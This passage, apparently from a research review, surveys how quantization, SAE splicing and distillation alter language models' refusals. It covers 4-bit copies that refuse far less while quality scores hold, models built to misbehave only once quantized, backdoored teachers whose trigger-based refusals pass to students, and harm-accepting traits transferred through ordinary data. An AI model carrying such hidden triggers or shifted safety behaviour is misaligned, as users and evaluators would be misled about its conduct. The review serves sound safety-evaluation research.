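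The method chooses the layer using the token that actually comes next, so the lower loss could come from access to the answer. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment using the model's own top prediction instead, and the loss fell by about as much. It fell by 0.44 nats on tokens that the original model already predicted correctly and rose by 0.14 nats on the others. The reconstruction thus makes the model more confident in its existing prediction, which lowers the loss when that prediction is right.

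It also moves the model much further from the original. Zeng and colleagues report a KL divergence of 495, against 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE at a single layer. The figures appear to be sums over sequences of 512 tokens, which would make them about 0.97 and 0.21 nats per token. Fine-tuning the decoder to reduce KL divergence lowered it from 495 to 98, but raised the loss to 0.07 nats above the original model's.

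They attribute the higher divergence to sharper predictions rather than to poor reconstruction. To support this, they split what the SAE had left out into a part along the gradient of the prediction and a part at right angles to it. Putting the second part back raised the loss by 0.33 nats, so leaving it out had improved the predictions. That may well be the right mechanism, but someone who uses an SAE to understand a model needs the spliced model to behave like the original, including where the original is unsure. Under random sampling, for example, the original might refuse a request 70% of the time and the spliced model 90% of the time. A researcher studying the spliced model would then overestimate how reliably the original refuses.

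## Quantized models compared with their originals

Quantization introduces error into nearly every weight matrix of a model that people go on to use, whereas sparse autoencoders introduce it into one layer of a model that researchers are studying. Kaya (2026) writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that people who run a chat model on a phone or laptop usually have a 4-bit copy, often made by a third party with a single command, while the developer evaluated the full-precision original. Researchers can compare the decisions of the two models directly by giving them the same prompts.

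### Answers that flip while accuracy stays the same

Developers have usually checked a quantized model by its accuracy on standard tests. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) showed that this can hide many changed answers. If the quantized model gets ten questions wrong that the original got right, and ten right that the original got wrong, its accuracy is unchanged although twenty answers differ. The paper proposed measuring flips, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right, and found that KL divergence correlates well with this measure.

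Quantization can also change a reward model's choices with little effect on its accuracy. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a 4-bit copy of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B reversed 3.99% of the original's choices between two answers. Its accuracy differed by only 0.03 percentage points, because changes from right to wrong almost exactly balanced changes from wrong to right.

A published KL divergence is a poor guide to the number of flips unless the model and the text are the same. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) made 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models and counted flips, the cases where a copy's most probable token differed from the original's. Since KL divergence grows with the square of a small error, the flip rate should be proportional to the square root of the divergence. It was, but the constant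 of proportionality ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats could correspond to a change in 1.3% of tokens or 5.7%.

Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, needs no such constant. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times for 95% of the copies. KL divergence does worse mainly because researchers average it over tokens before taking the square root, so a few badly disturbed tokens can dominate the average. In pairs of compressed copies measured on different models and texts, with flip rates at least 10% apart, KL divergence gave the wrong order 11% of the time and total variation 1% of the time. The rule failed for two newer models on computer code. It also covers only single tokens, and a changed token may not change the decision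 that the whole reply expresses.

### Stable quality with far fewer refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether developers can skip safety testing when a compressed model still writes well. The audit covers 51 model-format pairs, six baselines and 45 lower-precision copies, from six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Most of the copies are in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, at levels from 8 bits (Q8_0) down to about 2 (Q2_K). The other eleven are 4-bit copies made with GPTQ or AWQ, which use sample text to choose the rounded values.

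Kadadekar measured quality by coherence and by similarity to reference texts (BERTScore and ROUGE-L). The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. In nine pairs, the refusal rate fell by at least ten points while quality improved or fell by no more than two points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
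|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

This table includes seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies but none of the GGUF copies at 4 bits or more. A developer who checked only quality would have approved all nine copies.

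The large drops are better supported than the small ones. Kadadekar also had a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, label the replies. Under its labels, the largest change in refusal rate was 51 points among the GPTQ copies and 8 points among the Q3_K_S copies, which would remove the Q3_K_S row from the table. For one copy not in the table, the refusal rates from pattern matching and the judge differed by 65 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 90%. Kadadekar reports that none of the pairs in the table changed category under the second judge's labels, but no person checked either judge.

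The eight-point gains in BERTScore are also odd for a model that has only lost precision. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in llama.cpp and used other software for AWQ and GPTQ, so some of the difference between formats may come from the software.

Kadadekar then correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across the copies of each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Nearly every pairing would split this way even if quality and safety were unrelated, because six models with random signs would all have the same sign only about 3% of the time. With only a handful of copies per model, the result cannot show that the relationship really reverses from one model to another, but it does show that none of these quality scores tracked safety reliably enough for a developer to skip the safety tests.

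### Audits that found little change

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found much milder effects. They tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six sampling temperatures (a higher temperature makes token choice more random). A panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the share of successful attacks stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. It rose clearly in SmolLM3-3B, from 18.5% to 36.0%, but that model was already the weakest. Temperature affected the stability of individual decisions more than quantization did. The 4-bit copies used AWQ, one of the two methods that did badly in Kadadekar's audit.

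Other audits had mixed results. In 2025 Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized variants and, according to Kaya, found no method that was consistently safest. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that models kept refusing as precision fell, but bias in their answers to open-ended questions worsened, which a refusal test would not have detected.

Most of these audits used small models. Evidence on larger ones comes from a different kind of quantization, which compresses the key–value cache (the attention vectors a model stores for earlier tokens) and leaves the weights unchanged. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and found no bit width that was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, rose by only 3%.

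People can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once quantized.

### Which decisions break

A small error cannot reverse a decision that has a wide margin. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the flips of two models that choose from fixed options follow this pattern. For one of them, the original's top option had a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and these questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the format. A few answers flipped even where the original was at least 90% confident: 11 of 18,125 in one 4-bit copy of this model, and 28 of 19,233 in a 4-bit copy of the other. *QuantiBias* uses margins to explain why quantization spared refusals but not open-ended answers. If every refusal has a margin several times the size of the typical error, almost none will flip.

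It is less clear how quantization changes decision margins. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied sixteen models in 2026 and, according to Kaya's summary, found that quantization shrinks the margins rather than adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the shrinkage they propose as roughly linear. But if every margin shrank by the same proportion, the leading option would stay in the lead, so a reversal would require some other effect as well. Almeida Felicio looked at tokens whose margin was already small and found that compression narrowed it about as often as it widened it (50.4% of the time in the median case). The two findings may be compatible, since proportional shrinkage would hardly change a margin that is already close to zero.

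Different quantization methods tend to produce large errors on the same inputs. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found an average correlation of 0.82 between the errors of different 3- and 4-bit methods on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It may therefore be possible to predict which inputs are at risk without knowing which method was used. This would not show whether the quantized model will refuse more or less often, because a fragile decision can flip either way.

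### Errors in counting refusals

Some of the disagreement between audits may come from the way they count refusals. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, separate a real change from one that the detector creates. Let $r$ be the true refusal rate, $s$ the share of refusals that the detector recognizes, and $c$ the share of other replies that it correctly leaves uncounted. With subscript $f$ for full precision and $q$ for the quantized copy, the measured rate $m$ changes by

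$$m_q - m_f = (s_f + c_f - 1)(r_q - r_f) + (s_q - s_f)\,r_q - (c_q - c_f)(1 - r_q)$$

The first term is the true change, reduced by the detector's mistakes. It has the correct sign if the detector is better than chance. The other two terms are zero if the detector is equally accurate on both models. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after quantization, but the quantized version phrases its refusals differently, so the detector recognizes 80% of them instead of 90%. The measured refusal rate then drops by six points, although the true rate is the same.

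Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Their first detector searched the opening of each reply for 30 phrases, but it missed refusals that one model family wrote with a curly apostrophe. After they fixed this, the detector recorded an average drop in refusals of 4.7 points at 4 bits. They then had two people label 100 replies and used the labels to correct the counts. The corrected drop was 3.6 points, and replies that helped with the harmful request rose by 2.6 points. The other lost refusals, about one point, became replies that were neither refusals nor harmful.

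After the correction, the estimated rate of harmful replies was still higher at 4 bits than at full precision, but the increase was only a little over half of what the keyword count suggested. The correction assumes that the detectors' error rates don't depend on precision, and the labelled sample is too small to test this. If the rate of harmful replies among answers that the detectors classified the same way were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than at full precision, the estimated increase would disappear.

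Individual models also varied widely around the average. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 22.4 points in the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B but fell by 15.2 points in the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The scoring method also affects results on multiple-choice tests. SmolLM2-1.7B had to choose between correct and false answers to the same 2,000 questions. Its 4-bit copy did 9.8 points better than the original when Abbas and colleagues scored the average log-probability of each answer's text, but 13.6 points worse when they scored the probability of the answer's letter. They always listed the correct answer first, and quantization had changed which position the model preferred.

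### Changed labels in 8-bit copies

Auditors also need to know how many decisions would change under an error too small to matter. To measure this, Kaya used 8-bit copies of three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. On harmless text, the copies' cross-entropy loss differed from the originals' by at most 0.002 nats per token. Kaya used greedy decoding, and rerunning two of the originals gave exactly the same text, so any difference between a copy's output and its original's had to come from the weights.

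The 8-bit copies still produced different text from the originals for most of the 562 harmful requests. A judge model's label, harmful or not, changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the requests. The overall rate of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, none of them statistically significant. According to Kaya, many replies start close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a tiny error that changes an early token also changes the rest of the reply, and the label can change in either direction.

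The number of labels that change in a 4-bit copy doesn't show whether the copy has become less safe. In Qwen2.5-3B, 101 labels changed, 68 toward harmful replies and 33 away from them. In Llama-3.2-3B, 104 changed, split evenly between the two directions. The totals are similar, but only the Qwen copy had become more harmful. Random sampling alone causes about as many changes. Two sampled runs of the original model disagreed on 15.1% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya therefore tests the difference between the two directions of change. The total still matters to someone who needs every answer to stay the same.

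An 8-bit copy used as a baseline can itself behave differently from the original model. When Abbas and colleagues used an 8-bit method that also rounds activations, SmolLM2-1.7B refused nine to ten percentage points more often than at full precision. With the same method, processing the prompts in different batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of multiple-choice answers. In two of six models, this changed more answers than going from 16 to 8 bits did.

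### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya compared the 4-bit copies with their originals in two settings. In the first, the model received a harmful request and the opening of a compliant reply, which it continued. In the second, the model received a harmful request written to get around its safeguards and wrote the reply from the start.

In the first setting, the judge labelled 18.0% of the original Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful and 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's, a rise of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.8). The model showed no significant change in the second setting. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change in the first setting, but in the second its compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8% on 400 requests that Kaya had kept aside for this test. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

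Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer harmful requests after quantization, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop in compliance doesn't mean it became better at recognizing harm. A general loss of ability doesn't explain the shifts either, because Llama-3.2-3B had the largest shift but the smallest increase in loss on harmless text (0.038 nats per token, against 0.144 for Qwen2.5-3B).

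Kaya labelled some of the replies by hand to check the judge. Its labels matched Kaya's on 78% to 90% of replies, but it missed a lot of harmful content. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found harmful content in an estimated 21% of replies, while Kaya found it in 38%. Many of the disputed replies had begun to comply when the 128-token limit cut them off. The hand labels put Qwen2.5-3B's shift at 19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33, so the direction of the shift is well supported but its size is uncertain. Kaya was the only annotator, and the fall in Llama-3.2-3B's compliance was measured only with judge models.

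### Errors of the same size with a different pattern

A 4-bit copy is one of many ways to disturb the weights by a given amount. Perhaps any disturbance of that size would push Qwen2.5-3B toward compliance and Llama-3.2-3B toward refusal. To find out, Kaya took each weight matrix $W$, computed its rounding error $E$ as the quantized matrix minus $W$, and built new full-precision models with altered versions of the error:

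- The mirrored model uses $W - E$, so every weight moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.
- The shuffled models keep the same error values but rearrange them within small groups of weights.
- The Gaussian models replace the error with random noise that has the same length in every row of the matrix.
- The rescaled models use $W + aE$, with $a$ equal to one half or two.

As a check, Kaya also added the unaltered error to the original weights, and this reproduced both shifts. The table shows how much each model's compliance changed in the setting where its 4-bit copy had shifted.

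| Error | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama-3.2-3B (points) | Rise in Llama's loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | 0.066 to 0.069 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | 0.061 to 0.067 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

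The six random controls average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average differs significantly from zero. So random changes to the weights don't strongly tend to shift these models in one direction. The mirrored errors shifted both models in the opposite direction from the real errors. Neither mirrored result is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the result for the real error. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

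Kaya's experiment shows that the particular error matters, but not that rounding errors are generally worse than random errors of the same size. The random controls' effects average near zero, but individual ones reach seven points in Llama-3.2-3B, where the six controls have a standard deviation of about five points. A shift of ten points is large by comparison, though six controls are too few to show how rarely random errors would produce one. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where the real error had already produced a shift, which favours cases in which that error is unusually effective. The effect reverses when the error is mirrored and grows steadily with the error's size, but calculus predicts both for any small disturbance with a noticeable effect. For single tokens, Almeida Felicio found that standard compression methods move decision margins much as random noise does.

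The half-size error shows most clearly that measuring only output probabilities can miss changes in behaviour. It raised Llama-3.2-3B's loss on harmless text by 0.005 nats per token, which a routine check would probably miss, but lowered compliance by 5.8 points. Halving the error roughly halved the shift in behaviour but cut the rise in loss to about an eighth. A developer who reduces the error until the loss looks normal may therefore still leave a noticeable change in refusals.

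### Refusal directions that survive

Measuring activations might reveal changes that the loss doesn't show. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal in many chat models. Researchers can check whether quantization rotates this direction by computing the cosine similarity between the direction in the original model and the one in the quantized copy. A value of one means the two directions are identical.

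Kadadekar made this comparison for the AWQ and GPTQ copies and found a similarity above 0.97 in every one, which means an angle of at most 14 degrees. The similarity was no lower in the copies that had lost most of their refusals. Chhabra and Khalili reported in 2025 that the direction changes little under 8-bit and AWQ quantization, with a similarity above 0.99. But this similarity doesn't measure how far a given request pushes the activations along the direction, so a model could keep the direction and still refuse less because harmful requests no longer push the activations far enough.

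Kaya measured this distance, and it did not predict behaviour well either. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit copy's activations moved along the direction toward compliance, as its behaviour would suggest, and the mirrored error moved them the other way. But the activations moved almost as far toward compliance in one of the Gaussian controls and in a copy in another 4-bit format, MXFP4, neither of which was significantly more compliant. Across 15 versions of the model, the link between activation and behaviour was not statistically significant. It was barely significant across 14 versions of Llama-3.2-3B, where the doubled error reduced compliance the most but moved the activations toward compliance.

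### Whether the controlled test explains the disagreement

Kaya argues that audits can disagree even about the same model, because each quantized copy has its own rounding error. Results from other quantizers support this. An AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B showed nearly the same shift as the default 4-bit copy (+4.8 points), but an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B showed almost none (+1.0). Copies of both models in llama.cpp's common Q4_K_M format showed no shift, although quantization changed the labels of 15.8% and 11.5% of the prompts. Neither the number of bits nor the rise in loss predicted which copies would shift.

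The measured effect of 4-bit quantization also depends on the test. When the test supplied the start of each reply, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B appeared less safe than the original and 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B appeared unchanged. When the models started their own replies, Qwen appeared unchanged and Llama more cautious. The two settings used different requests, so the way the reply began may not be the only reason for the difference.

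These effects can explain why audits differ by several points or in the direction of the change, but not the drops of more than 50 points in Kadadekar's audit. Abbas and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B in NF4, a 4-bit format, on harmful requests from the same public collection, and refusals changed by only 0.4 points. Kadadekar recorded losses of 62 and 68 points for AWQ and GPTQ copies of a Llama 3.2 model of the same size. The two studies used different quantizers, software and counting methods, and nobody has run the matched controls on Kadadekar's copies. Kaya's results also cover only three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters under greedy decoding, so they don't show how often much larger models shift.

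## Students trained on a teacher's outputs

A distilled student learns its teacher's behaviour from examples, unlike a quantized model, which starts with a rounded copy of the original's weights. The examples are usually ordinary questions and tasks, and developers usually test the student on similar ones. A student can do well on such tests and still refuse fewer harmful requests than its teacher, or pick up habits that nobody meant to pass on.

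### Sampled text and full probabilities

A student can imitate text sampled from the teacher or match the teacher's full next-token probabilities. The two losses are equal when averaged over many samples, so with unlimited text the same student would minimise both.

When text is limited, a student trained on a teacher's sampled replies can learn less about rare behaviour than one trained on the teacher's probabilities. If a teacher opens 1% of its replies to some kind of prompt with a refusal, there is a 37% chance that 100 sampled replies contain no refusal. A student trained on the probabilities is given the 1% figure on every one of those prompts.

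### Agreement with the teacher and accuracy on the task

A student's accuracy is how often its answers are correct, and its agreement is how often they match the teacher's. Two models that are each right on 80% of questions may agree on as few as 60%. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) separates the two measures using more than 4,000 models trained on images, sound and text. The students were trained to minimize a weighted sum of the ordinary loss on the correct labels and the KL divergence from the teacher, with weight $\alpha$ on the divergence. One set of control models had no teacher, and another used the same loss as the students but with a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability.

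The fake teacher often produced the most accurate student. On a set of recorded spoken words, its best students reached 89.2% accuracy, against 88.7% with a real teacher and 87.0% with none. The fake teacher's equal probabilities discourage overconfidence, which can improve accuracy by itself, so a rise in accuracy alone does not show that a student has learned anything from its teacher. Real teachers gave the best accuracy in some settings, including a small language model trained on Shakespeare (58.3%, against 57.8% with the fake teacher).

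Agreement between student and teacher rose in many settings, mostly on the teacher's mistakes. In the Shakespeare model, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same imbalance wherever students had clearly learned from the teacher. They explain it with the gradient of the loss. For a wrong class $k$, to which the student gives probability $p_k$ and the teacher $q_k$, the derivative with respect to the student's logit is $p_k - \alpha q_k$, so training pushes $p_k$ toward $\alpha q_k$.

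The imbalance could arise even if distillation doesn't favour mistakes, because models trained separately already agree on most of what the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise. Suppose a control agrees with the teacher on 90% of the teacher's correct predictions and 55% of its wrong ones. If the teacher is right 57% of the time, the two would disagree on about 25% of all predictions, close to the rate for the Shakespeare control. If distillation removed a fifth of the disagreements in each group, agreement would rise by 2 points on correct predictions and 9 on wrong ones, which is close to the observed pattern.

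However, students do copy specific mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a teacher on text in which "tha" replaced every "the". On the test prompts, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times. A student with $\alpha = 0.9$ wrote it about 436 times, and a control with no teacher wrote it about 106 times.

### Refusals lost through harmless training

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether distillation on harmless tasks weakens refusal. The students were small chat models that already refused most harmful requests, and the teachers were larger models from the same families. The training data was Dolly, a public collection of instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss came from the reference answers and half from the KL divergence between teacher and student.

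The students' training also differed in the prompt template, the format that wraps each request. A chat template adds special markers showing where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Some students trained with these markers and others on the same text without them, but all took the main tests with markers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each student complied with in two public test sets.

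| Student and test | Before training | Fine-tuned, no markers | Distilled, no markers | Fine-tuned, chat markers | Distilled, chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 12.2 | 29.8 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 28.7 | 19.2 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
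| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 35.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Distillation with chat markers increased compliance in every row. It more than tripled Gemma's compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, while the student's score for following ordinary instructions rose from 22.4 to 30.2. A developer who looked only at the second score would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in harmful compliance.

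The fine-tuned models were trained on the reference answers without a teacher, and in several of them refusal fell about as much as in the distilled models. The teacher's probabilities therefore explain little of the damage in Qwen or in Gemma's SORRY-Bench result. They matter more for Llama on HarmBench, where distillation was 17 points worse than fine-tuning in both formats.

Budathoki and colleagues also gave the markers to only one of the two models during distillation. They conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage, but their figures better fit the explanation that the damage depends on the two models' formats matching. Giving markers to the student alone raised compliance by only one or two points. For Llama on HarmBench, compliance stayed close to its starting level whenever the formats differed and was much higher whenever they matched, whether both models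 had markers or neither did.

Distilling without markers can protect refusals, but the protection depends on whether people include the markers when they use the model. When Budathoki and colleagues also left the markers out of the test, Gemma distilled without them complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9% for the original model in the same format. Compliance rose by 15 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen. Anyone who can download a model's weights can leave out the markers.

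Some of this damage was visible in the activations. After distillation with markers, the cosine similarity between a student's old and new refusal directions was between 0.53 and 0.75, whereas quantization had left the direction almost unchanged even in copies that refused far less. But the similarity stayed at 0.97 for Llama distilled without markers, even though its compliance on HarmBench had more than doubled.

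### Traits gained from unrelated text

A student can also acquire a trait that its training text never mentions. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe the original 2025 demonstration by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher that preferred a particular animal generated sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer the same animal, even after filtering had removed any explicit reference to it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights, and gave a theoretical reason why a shared starting point should matter.

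The argument takes a few lines of calculus. Let the student start from the weights the teacher had before it acquired the trait, and let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that produced the trait. Let $J$ now be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, on whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step on half the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

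$$\Delta^\top \left(\eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly toward that change whenever the change affects the outputs, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. Using KL divergence puts the matrix $F$ from the local rule between $J^\top$ and $J$, and the inner product still cannot be negative. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to $\Delta$, and the argument fails. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only the first step and that later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher's change.

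*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether gradient alignment lasts over multiple training steps. It uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, but it still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradient of the student's loss and the gradient for recognizing digits were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but their inner product was positive at 78% of the steps.

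When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%. The KL divergence curves during training looked the same with and without this change. Two students with practically the same measured error therefore differed by 45 percentage points in accuracy on a task that the error measure did not cover.

Later experiments show that a shared starting model is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo used small open language models whose initial weights and pretraining data order they could vary. They trained students on number sequences under many settings and counted how often a student preferred the target animal more than any control did. This happened in 97% of runs when student and teacher came from the same model, and the median rise in those runs was 35 points. With different initial weights and data order, it happened in 19% of runs, with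 a median rise of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer across models.

Starting from the same model as the teacher mattered less when students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities on text the students had generated. Same-model pairs then had no consistent advantage, and the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, the probabilities these students matched included those for animal names, even though no animals appeared in the text. In a related test, removing those names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

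In some models, the student can also learn much of the teacher's preference just from how often the teacher uses each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in their Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a fixed vector that shifts its activations in the way the trait shifts the teacher's.

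### How transfer grows with the change to the teacher

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's loss of refusal passes to its student. They weakened refusal in two 7-billion-parameter chat models by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction from the activations. Each weakened teacher answered the same set of harmless prompts, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. They trained a control student on answers from the unaltered teacher. The transfer ratio is the student's extra compliance with harmful requests, relative to the control, divided by the teacher's extra compliance.

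| Steering strength | Llama 2 teacher complies (%) | Qwen2.5 teacher complies (%) | Llama 2 student complies (%) | Qwen2.5 student complies (%) | Llama 2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

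The Llama students hardly changed until their teacher had almost stopped refusing requests, while the Qwen students' compliance rose steadily. The ratio, which works like an amplification factor, varies within both families, so a result for a slightly altered teacher would not predict the result for a badly altered one. The exact values are uncertain because each is based on 100 test requests. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate. König and colleagues did not compare against steering along random directions, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the teacher's activations in any direction.

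### Correct answers that shift later choices about risk

Traits can also pass to students through the kind of data that developers actually use for distillation. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (October 2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B as teachers on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid it. On ManagerBench, a test in which an AI agent must choose between its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people, the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of cases and the harm-avoiding one in 56.3%. The teachers' scores on knowledge tests and their refusals of harmful requests did not change significantly.

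Both teachers then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, and trained three smaller models on the answers: Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B. The two Qwen2.5-7B students, one from each teacher, avoided harm in 31.0% and 58.7% of cases. The 27.7-point gap is almost as large as the gap between the teachers. The same students scored 57.9% and 56.0% on unseen science questions, so the difference in harm avoidance could not be detected from their accuracy, nor could it be detected consistently with standard refusal tests.

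The effect was less reliable with teachers based on Mistral Small. For Granite-4.1-8B, the choice of teacher then made almost no difference.

Students picked up much of the trait from a small share of the tokens. Given the same preceding text, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of positions. These tokens were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the loss, the gap between students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite-4.1-8B. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not have this effect. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap. Teachers also passed on the trait when they only scored text that the students had written.

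### Which traits pass through sampled text

Sampled text can reveal a trait that slightly changes the teacher's choices everywhere. Suppose the trait moves one common choice between two words from 50:50 to 52:48. One such choice provides about 0.0008 nats of evidence, but a million provide about 800. A behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase provides no evidence if the phrase never occurs in the training prompts.

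*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two cases. Some teachers had trained on questions from GPQA or ARC-Challenge, two tests of scientific knowledge, and this training should affect their outputs broadly. Others had a backdoor that made them refuse when a prompt contained a trigger and answer normally otherwise. Students learned from the teacher's sampled text or its probabilities, using either number sequences or 3,000 questions from Dolly. The table gives averages over four students. The trigger here is the common words "name", "difference" and "many", inserted at random places in the prompt.

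| Training | GPQA accuracy (%) | ARC-Challenge accuracy (%) | Refusals with the trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Numbers, sampled text | 29.4 | 75.1 | 1.1 |
| Numbers, probabilities | 28.2 | 74.7 | 5.0 |
| Dolly, sampled text | 31.1 | 75.9 | 1.1 |
| Dolly, probabilities | 31.1 | 75.2 | 57.5 |

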